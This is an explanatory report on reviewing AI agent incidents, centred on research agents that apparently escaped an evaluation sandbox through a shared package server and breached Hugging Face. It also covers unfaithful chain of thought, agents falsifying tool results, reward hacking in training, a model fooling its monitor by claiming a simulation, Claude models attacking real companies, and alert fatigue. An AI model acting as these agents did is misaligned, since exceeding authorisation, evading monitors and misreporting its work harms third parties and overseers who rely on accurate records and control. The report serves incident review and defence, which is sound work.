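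Reviewers can't assume that a chain of thought shows why a model acted as it did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the work is long and difficult. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it can hardly plan a break-in over several days without writing some of the plan down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models needed considerable help to hide their intentions on tasks they couldn't do without written reasoning. Both experiments used older models than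 the ones in the Hugging Face incident.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it sometimes learned to hide its undesirable behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, because if so, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

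A chain of thought is better evidence for what it contains than for what it leaves out. When an agent writes that it is about to exceed its authority and then does so, reviewers can give the statement a lot of weight. METR reports that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, as opposed to automated checks. This is weaker evidence that the agents had no such motives, because they may have had them without writing them down, and METR acknowledges that its search could have missed stronger examples.

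METR's report also gives many passages of reasoning only in paraphrase, so readers can't check whether the original wording supports METR's interpretation.

### What drove the agents out of bounds

OpenAI also looked for causes in patterns across many runs. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model OpenAI had tested had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

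Some of the 198 tasks that were never solved may be very hard rather than impossible. METR reports that the benchmark's creators consider 30–40% of the target programs impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, which is well above 22%. Both figures could be right if models got correct answers to some of the impossible tasks by an unintended route.

OpenAI says the difficulty of the tasks was a significant factor in leading models to probe their surroundings. The correlation is strong, but there are other explanations for at least part of it. An agent that can't finish its task probably works longer, so it has more time to come across the board. Agents also have more reason to discuss a task when they are stuck on it. The 93% refers to tasks discussed, so we can't tell from it how many of the agents on the board had tasks they could have solved.

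One transcript supports OpenAI's explanation more directly. The agent that started the main message board found early on that it could leave entries on the package server. It did not use them to seek help until about seven hours later, after it decided that its task was impossible. Another agent gave its reasons for continuing the attack: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These passages make it plausible that impossible tasks contributed to the agents going out of bounds. To demonstrate this, OpenAI would need to run the same model on the same tasks, with the flaw made exploitable in half of them, and compare how often the agents went out of bounds.

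Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. This comparison is closer to an experiment, because OpenAI set the limits rather than the agents. Still, differences in the groups' tasks or models could explain some of the gap. The extra reasoning may have made agents more willing to break rules, or it may have given equally willing agents more chances to do so. In the second case, a lower limit would reduce incidents, but the model would be just as willing to break rules.

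A third set of findings concerns training. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and outputs from past training runs and found tasks in which the model had earned a reward for going beyond what it was allowed to do. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site had no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and was rewarded for this too.

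Training of this kind makes rewarded behaviour more likely, which explains how these episodes could have led to the incident. OpenAI also found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Over that run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents shouldn't have had, rose sharply.

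The timing fits, but a model also becomes more capable during training, so it might probe its surroundings more often just because it has become better at it. To test whether the faulty tasks caused the behaviour, OpenAI could train one copy of a model with them and another without, but this would be expensive. Nobody outside the company has checked this part of the account, since METR's remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

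After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Replacing the lighter scaffold and system prompt used in research with those from OpenAI's commercial products could cut the rate by more than 99%. This is the only comparison in which OpenAI changed the setup, so it is much better evidence of cause than the correlations. However, OpenAI describes the result as preliminary, and because it changed the scaffold and prompt together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

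A careful review would therefore list the light scaffold and prompt together as a contributing factor with preliminary experimental support. It would list the long reasoning limits as a probable factor, since OpenAI varied them but may not have kept the tasks and models the same. The impossible tasks and the faulty training rewards are also probable factors, but OpenAI reports no experiment that varied either. Its plans include training models to exploit weaknesses in rewards and graders less often. This is sensible even before the cause is proven, because an agent shouldn't be rewarded for breaking into things in any case.

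### Checking the logs

This reconstruction depends on accurate transcripts, and the agents had a reason to tamper with them. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate. METR found that agents had deliberately falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts it studied, or more than 7%.

The falsified results that METR found were all small tests and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but it can't rule them out because more sophisticated falsification would be harder to detect. In the known cases, the transcript still correctly showed what the model had read, but not what the agent's command had done. A reviewer could use such a transcript to study why the agent took its next step, but would need another source to establish what had happened on the machine.

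OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI. The graders and monitors may use different logs from the ones METR received, but OpenAI doesn't address the discrepancy in its report, which METR hadn't seen before publication.

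Records can also be incomplete even if no one has tampered with them. METR found that most of its transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated environments sometimes reset. Some transcripts also appeared to stop early. A reviewer who finds a gap should look for a technical explanation before suspecting concealment.

The best check is a second record that the agent couldn't alter. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity there. Someone investigating the shop could similarly compare the agent's transcripts with the payment company's statement and look into any refund that appears in only one of them.

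The authoritative copy of the log should be somewhere the agent can't reach. Some of OpenAI's agents edited or deleted log files inside their own environments, even though they recognised that the authoritative copy was elsewhere. METR found no case in which an agent changed that copy after the fact, though it can't rule this out.

### Using models to find the failure

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for any team to read in that time. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and spot-checked the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

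METR lists this as a limitation of its findings. The agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and METR expects others remain. The agents also often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct look better than it was. A more basic problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. Reviewers could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the work, and by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves instead of only the passages a model picked out.

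Automated failure attribution tries to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, and research on it gives a rough idea of how far to trust such analysis. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. The highest accuracy among early methods was 53.5% for finding the agent and about 14% for finding the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

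Later methods have improved on this. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues asked a model to work out what would probably have happened if a given step had gone differently. The model found the right step in 47% of cases from automatically generated systems and 29% of cases from hand-built systems, which have longer and more complicated logs. That is good enough to suggest where a reviewer should start reading, but the model still names the wrong step more often than the right one. It also only predicts how the alternative would have turned out, whereas resampling from the suspected step would test whether the outcome changes.

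These benchmarks assume that each failure has one responsible agent and one decisive step. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent asked the others for Hugging Face credentials, another found some and later worked out how to extract files from the company's server, and a third was the first to run its own commands there. Hundreds more were pursuing the same goal. If any one of the three had stopped, another might well have taken its place, so a reviewer who named a single culprit would probably be wrong.

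## How long the failure went undetected

Once reviewers have a dated record of what an agent did, they can measure the failure's detection latency, which is the time from the start of the failure until someone able to act recognised it as a failure. To shorten it, a company also needs to know how long each step in detecting the failure took.

### Four intervals

Reviewers can divide the timeline into four intervals:

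1. From onset to the first recorded signal. A signal is any trace of the failure in a log, a transcript or a complaint, whether or not anyone reads it.
2. From the signal to an alert, when a person first hears that something is odd. The news may come from a monitor, a colleague or a customer.
3. From the alert to correct recognition, when someone able to act understands that the agent is failing, and roughly how.
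4. From recognition to containment, when the agent can do no more harm.

The first three add up to the detection latency. The fourth measures the response, but it belongs on the same timeline because the harm can continue until the response ends.

The online shop sent out wrong refunds for nine days. Suppose the payment log recorded the first one within seconds. The next day, a customer wrote to ask why she had received money, and an employee read her message, took the payment for a typing error and reversed it. A week later, a third such message arrived, and someone finally looked at the agent. The shop had its alert after one day and needed seven or eight more to understand it, so another monitor might only have produced another alert for staff to misread. If the messages had instead sat unread for a week, the latency would still have been nine days, but the shop would have needed someone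 to check the inbox.

Averaging over many incidents hides even more. If a company finds nine failures within an hour and a tenth after 83 days, its mean latency is just over eight days, which is far from the actual figure for any of them. The median is at most an hour, which gives no sign of the 83-day failure, the only one that needs attention. A review should therefore give all four intervals for each serious incident.

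### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI has published enough dates to work out the intervals for the Hugging Face incident. In the table, "the server" is the internal package server where OpenAI's agents left messages for each other.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened | Who noticed, by OpenAI's account | Days before 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents wrote their first known file to the server | No one reported | 91 |
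| 12 May | An agent posted the first message, asking for a missing file | No one reported | 69 |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this date, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | Something scanned the internal network for open services | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation | 23 |
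| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought the server down | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control, and took the server offline | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new board | No one reported | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems | No one reported | 9 |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping runs | 1 |

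OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, 69 days after the first message. The first interval was zero, because the message was itself a file on OpenAI's server. It took about 14 days for a person to notice anything, and about 55 more, roughly four-fifths of the total, for the company to recognize what it was dealing with.

This depends on treating the team's observation in late May as an alert. A reviewer who counts only automatic alerts would date the alert to 27 June, which gives 46 days from signal to alert and 23 from alert to recognition. Treating the May observation as the alert is more useful, because the team had already seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't explain what happened after that observation, which is one of the first things a reviewer would want to know.

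The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the agents as hacking for two months "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". No one knew everything the agents were doing, but several groups at OpenAI had seen parts of it. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Eight days later, different evidence showed that someone had taken over the server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Staff repaired the server, evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

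OpenAI doesn't say why the June alert seemed harmless. It may be because the alert came from a test of hacking ability, where a network scan looks like ordinary work. A responder looking at a single run could also easily have missed the important fact that agents in separate runs were helping one another get out.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led to the answer came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI.

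Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alert, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. They were right not to wait, because agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores during those hours. Containment took several more days. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using that family of research models. It then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

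These dates come mainly from OpenAI. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings but did not specify which ones. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited METR's review to the week of the attack. METR therefore could not check the signals from May and June, which account for most of the delay.

### When the failure began

The Hugging Face incident went undetected for either 9 or 91 days, depending on when the reviewer starts counting. The best starting point for reviewing the theft of Hugging Face's data is 11 July, but that date is far too late for reviewing why OpenAI lost control of its agents.

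The boundary test for incidents narrows the choice of start date. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, which was a near miss. On 26 May agents succeeded, so isolation had broken down by then. A stricter reviewer might choose 13 May, when an agent with permitted internet access used someone else's access token to search Hugging Face. The first message, on 12 May, is harder to classify. The agent needed no security flaw to post it, because OpenAI had given all the agents a shared credential for the server. Whether it crossed a boundary depends on whether OpenAI had told agents not to communicate.

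Dating the onset is harder still when a behaviour gradually becomes more common, as out-of-bounds probing did during the training of OpenAI's research model. The rise has no first day, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold. Suppose the share of runs with such probing climbs steadily from 0.1% to 2.1% over forty days, and staff recognise the problem on the fortieth. If the threshold is 0.5%, the failure began on day 8 and went unrecognised for 32 days, but if it is 1%, the failure began on day 18 and went unrecognised for 22.

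Reviewers who wait until after an incident to choose the threshold for when a failure began can make the delay look long or short. OpenAI now plans to set severity-based thresholds for intervening during training. If it keeps to them, later reviewers will have a start date based on a threshold set before the outcome was known. Where no threshold existed, reviewers can give a range of start dates, from the earliest trace of the failure to the first harm, and explain both ends.

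### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to date the break-in to between 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June (18 June in UTC). OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

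OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, after another 29 days, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency's staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in.

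There seems to have been no warning of the Medicare break-in, unlike in the Hugging Face case, where people saw warnings and misread them. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that this review followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Without that discovery, the Medicare break-in might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Nothing in Information Age's timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed it independently.

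A review of this case also needs to measure the time between when the developer recognized the failure and when the victim was notified, which the four intervals above leave out. OpenAI knew that its agent had misbehaved, but only Services Australia could repair the portal or take it down. A review that stopped measuring on 12 August would miss more than a third of the delay before the portal went offline.

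ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". A developer has some reason to check first, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. But OpenAI had informed Hugging Face on the same day it found evidence of a connection. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also apologised for its handling of the case.

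OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times. Any incident it finds from that month will have gone undetected for most of a year, so the more thorough search will raise the company's average detection time. If a company is judged on that average, it has a reason not to search for old incidents.

### Faults that look like ordinary variation

People sometimes see signs of a failure without recognizing them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. These were ordinary bugs rather than agent incidents, but an agent running on an affected model would have received worse output even though its own instructions and tools hadn't changed.

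On 5 August 2025 a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Some users complained of poor answers early that month, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. New code introduced two more bugs on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers greatly increased the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

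A calculation with invented complaint rates shows why the early reports didn't stand out. Suppose users complain about 2% of normal answers and 50% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 2% to about 2.4%, which could easily be mistaken for normal weekly variation. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to 9.7%.

Test scores had a similar problem. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, chance can move its score by about 2.5 points in either direction. Misrouting 0.8% of the questions would lower the score by less than one point, even if every misrouted answer were wrong. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It has since promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

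The averages also hid how unevenly the problem affected users. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong. Comparing complaints by server type might have exposed the routing bug much sooner than watching the total. But Anthropic had no clear way to link complaints to its recent changes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Those rules protect users, which may justify some delay in detecting failures.

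One of the later bugs was even less predictable. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status log, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations. The routing fix didn't reach all customers on Amazon's cloud service until 18 September. Containment therefore also has more than one possible date, and the later one is correct for those customers.

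### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring every run automatically could shorten long delays in detection. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends systems that track an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the case to a person. It also warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

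Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad runs (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of good ones (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 runs, 10 are bad, and the monitor flags 9 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 good runs, which is about 1,000. Staff therefore receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

At ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes 168 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. Someone who checks fifty alerts chosen at random has a 64% chance of finding nothing real. People who keep finding nothing will probably start to dismiss alerts quickly, which moves the delay from the second interval to the third.

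Better recall hardly helps. A monitor that caught every bad run would produce 10 real alerts among about 1,010. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more:

| False-alarm rate | Alerts per 100,000 runs | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 9 | 47% |

One way to get there is to run a second monitor on the runs the first one flags. If the second is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 8 of the 18 remaining alerts are real, but the pair catches only 81% of bad runs. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a run that fools one monitor may well fool another built in a similar way.

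The calculation also depends on how common bad runs are. Suppose a company uses the original monitor only on a risky evaluation in which 10% of runs are bad. Out of 1,000 runs, it would raise 99 alerts, and 90 of them would be real. A company that can't check alerts from all its runs should start with those where it expects trouble, such as tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off.

Staff can also look for alerts that have something in common. False alarms will often be scattered across unrelated tasks, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept returning to one package server. Nine alerts about the same server in one day deserve more attention than nine about different things, even if each alert looks minor.

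### How fast detection has to be

The target for detection latency should depend on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. Partnership on AI names three factors that increase the need for real-time detection: high stakes, actions that are hard to reverse, and broad affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do). The shop's agent makes payments, which Partnership on AI classes as irreversible, and its memory carries errors from one run to the next. A daily check of refunds would have limited the damage to one day instead of nine, but only a check before payment would have protected the first customer. For an agent that drafts product descriptions for a person to edit, checking a weekly sample would probably be enough.

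According to Partnership on AI, monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, so a company has a reason to watch some agents more closely than others.

At Hugging Face, detection had to be fast to be useful. According to OpenAI's event table, agents obtained the first secrets at 04:38 on 11 July and posted credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. A daily check by OpenAI could have missed all of this.

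OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced". The 30 minutes appear to start when a monitor flags the activity, so the goal does not limit how long a monitor takes to detect it.

The rule for responding to an alert may matter more. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could still share a stolen password in that time, but a pause within an hour of the first theft would have come well before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

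### OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring

OpenAI also claims that if its current monitoring had been running at the time, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and there were many of them. Even a monitor with only a 10% chance of flagging each misbehaving agent would have a 96% chance of flagging at least one of thirty. That chance would be lower if the monitor tended to miss the same behaviour every time, but a large group of agents is still harder to overlook than one.

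The evidence is weak, though. OpenAI tested its own system on a past incident whose details it already knew, and says hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour. Catching the incident that prompted the improvements is little evidence that the system would catch the next one, in which agents may behave differently. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged one run in five would have caught the agents too, but it would have produced more alerts than anyone could review.

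It's also unclear what OpenAI means by the initial activity. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, about three days before they took the first secrets from Hugging Face, but the first message was two months earlier, in May. A monitor that detected the problem then would have given far more than a day's warning, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested the system on runs from that month.

METR's use of models to read the transcripts is another reason for caution. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the resulting analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's monitors may do better than METR's models, because flagging a suspicious run is easier than explaining it, but they could still fail to flag a broken rule when the agent gives an excuse for it.

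Even if the claim is right, it covers only the alert, not how staff would have responded. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and traced it to the right evaluation. Paging staff again on 9 or 10 July would have prevented the breach only if they had then stopped the runs.

A more convincing test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen, mixed with a realistic number of harmless runs. An outside group could choose the cases and record how many the monitor caught, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. The test should also include the staff on call, without telling them which alerts are real, because in May, June and July OpenAI lost most of its time after people had noticed something wrong.

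## Which guardrails applied and what they missed

A guardrail, or automatic safeguard, can fail in at least five ways, one of which is to raise an alert that nobody acts on. Reviews often record only that "the guardrail failed", but the fix for one kind of failure may do nothing for another.

### Five findings

Sometimes no guardrail existed. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research systems. The remedy is to build the missing guardrail, which a model may be able to draft. *AIR*, a framework for responding to agent incidents, writes a new rule after each incident to block similar ones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in its own tests on three types of agent, but a rule written after one incident may not help with a different one.

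In other cases someone had switched the guardrail off. OpenAI's products use cyber classifiers to detect and block dangerous hacking requests, but OpenAI ran ExploitGym without them to measure the most its models could do. More accurate classifiers wouldn't have helped, because none were running. Reviewers should ask who approved the decision, how long it was meant to last, and what protected everyone else in the meantime.

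An agent can also take a route that the guardrail doesn't examine. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent then got out through the internal package server. Stricter rules on direct connections would not have stopped it, so engineers had to close the other route or put a guardrail on it. Closing one flaw may not close the route. OpenAI had blocked the known vulnerable paths on that server on 5 and 6 July, but agents got out through a separate flaw on 8 July. After the incident, OpenAI removed the server from the agents' environment.

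In some incidents, the guardrail examined the action and wrongly allowed it. Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on a past run in which a Claude model had attacked real systems. The monitor would have missed the attack because the model claimed in its written reasoning that everything was a simulation. Engineers can add a case like this to the monitor's tests, give the monitor better evidence, or make it more sensitive and accept more false alarms.

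Finally, the guardrail may have flagged the action, but no one stopped it. OpenAI's responders traced the 27 June alert to the right evaluation and let the evaluation run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. A more sensitive monitor could make this worse by giving people more alerts to dismiss. The remedy is a rule about what happens after a flag, and Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

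The Hugging Face incident involved at least four of the five. The classifiers were off, the research systems lacked proper monitoring of agents' reasoning, agents bypassed the network controls, and staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert. If reviewers had recorded only one of these failures, the others would have gone unfixed.

### Instructions and enforced controls

A guardrail in this sense is an enforced control, meaning code outside the model that works the same way whatever the model outputs. A line in a prompt doesn't qualify, because the model may follow it, misread it or ignore it. The online shop's policy might forbid its agent to refund more than $200, and the agent will usually comply. If the payment service also rejects larger refunds, the limit holds even when the agent doesn't comply.

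Instructions can fail even when a model seems to be trying to follow them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a web form. The model submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another case, its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a control that doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

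Instructions are still worth including, because they take little effort to write and can cover situations that no programmer foresaw. But they only make harm less likely, so a review should list them separately from enforced controls. It should also quote them exactly. As Forlini notes, OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt given to the ExploitGym agents, so outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI told them to stay inside the test.

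### A boundary that nobody checked

A prompt can also describe a control that doesn't exist. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

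The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the models with access, and neither company had noticed.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company of the same name, where it got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

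No guardrail on internet access existed, although both companies believed one did. Because nobody had chosen to switch it off, the companies had not considered what should replace it. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Trying to load a public web page from inside each environment beforehand would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

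Anthropic also asks them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the isolation fails. A false claim can itself do damage, because a model that accepts it has a reason to treat every system it reaches as part of the exercise.

Better wording might not have been enough. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, after resampling the runs with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. The edits to the Mythos 5 run changed evidence about whether its surroundings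 were real, so they don't establish how it would respond to a plain prohibition, but the result is a good reason not to rely on one.

Anthropic's first search also left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair for the period before the review, because Anthropic had generally run automated checks on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact, and it began the wider search because of OpenAI's disclosure.

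### Building a coverage table

Guardrail coverage is the share of harmful actions, across all the routes open to the agent, that at least one working guardrail catches. To estimate it, reviewers can make a table with possible harmful actions as rows and guardrails as columns. They start with what the agent did in the incident, then add other harmful actions its tools and access allowed. If the agent could do the same harm by two routes, each route gets its own row.

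Reviewers should fill in the cells by testing, because a design document describes only how a guardrail is supposed to work. Suppose the shop has four guardrails:

- a payment cap, which rejects refunds above $200
- a recipient check, in which a second model compares the person being paid with the person who complained (staff switched it off during a sale because it was slow)
- a reply filter, which blocks chat replies containing someone's address
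- a duplicate report, which emails the manager a list of orders refunded twice

The reviewers try 20 examples of each harmful action in a copy of the system. (The numbers are invented.)

| Harmful action | Payment cap | Recipient check | Reply filter | Duplicate report | Stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding the wrong customer | – | Off | – | – | 0 |
| Refunding more than $200 by mistake | Blocks 20 | – | – | – | 20 |
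| Refunding the same order twice | – | – | – | Flags 20, manager never opens it | 0 |
| Revealing an address in a chat reply | – | – | Blocks 17, misses 3 | – | 17 |
| Revealing an address in the note attached to a refund | – | – | Doesn't examine notes | – | 0 |
| Saving a false rule to memory | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The guardrails stop 37 of the 120 actions (31% coverage). The payment cap also runs on refunds to the wrong customer, but it checks only the amount, so its cell in that row is blank.

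The table also helps the shop decide what to fix first. A perfect reply filter for chat would stop only 3 more actions. If staff switch the recipient check back on and it catches 18 of the 20 wrong-customer refunds, coverage would rise to 55 out of 120, or 46%. Getting the manager to act on the duplicate report could add another 20.

The single percentage weights every row equally, so the shop should also consider how often each action happens and how much harm it does. A table contains only the actions somebody thought of. A similar table at OpenAI in April 2026 might well have had no row for agents leaving one another messages on a package server.

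### Why layers don't simply multiply

When several guardrails check the same action, multiplying their miss rates gives the share of harmful actions that get past all of them only if the misses are independent. This means that a harmful action that gets past one guardrail is no more likely than any other harmful action to get past the next. If three guardrails each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 0.1% get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same actions, 10% get through, and the second and third guardrails add no protection.

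Even a partial overlap matters a lot. Suppose that 5% of harmful actions fool all three guardrails, and that each one independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they let through slightly more than 5%, which is 50 times the figure from multiplying. The general formula is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

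Reviewers can estimate how often guardrail B misses the actions that A missed by running B on only those actions. Confirming a very low miss rate for all three guardrails together takes much more testing. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need to test about 3,000 harmful actions, and at least one guardrail would have to stop each of them.

Guardrails that depend on the same information tend to miss the same failures. If the shop's recipient check reads the same misleading note as the agent and the same search results, which lack order numbers, it will probably approve the same wrong customer. A rule that compares the payment with the original order would be less likely to repeat the mistake. OpenAI also concludes from the Hugging Face incident that companies need overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

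Anthropic tested several guardrails on its first three incidents. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses a classifier to check each proposed action before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. The reasoning monitor reads transcripts afterwards, so it could have reported an attack but not prevented it.

| Incident | Cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Reasoning monitor |
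|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the target's name | Block | Blocks | Catches |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Block | Blocks | Misses |
| Research model breaks into an unrelated company | Block | Mostly fails to block | Catches |

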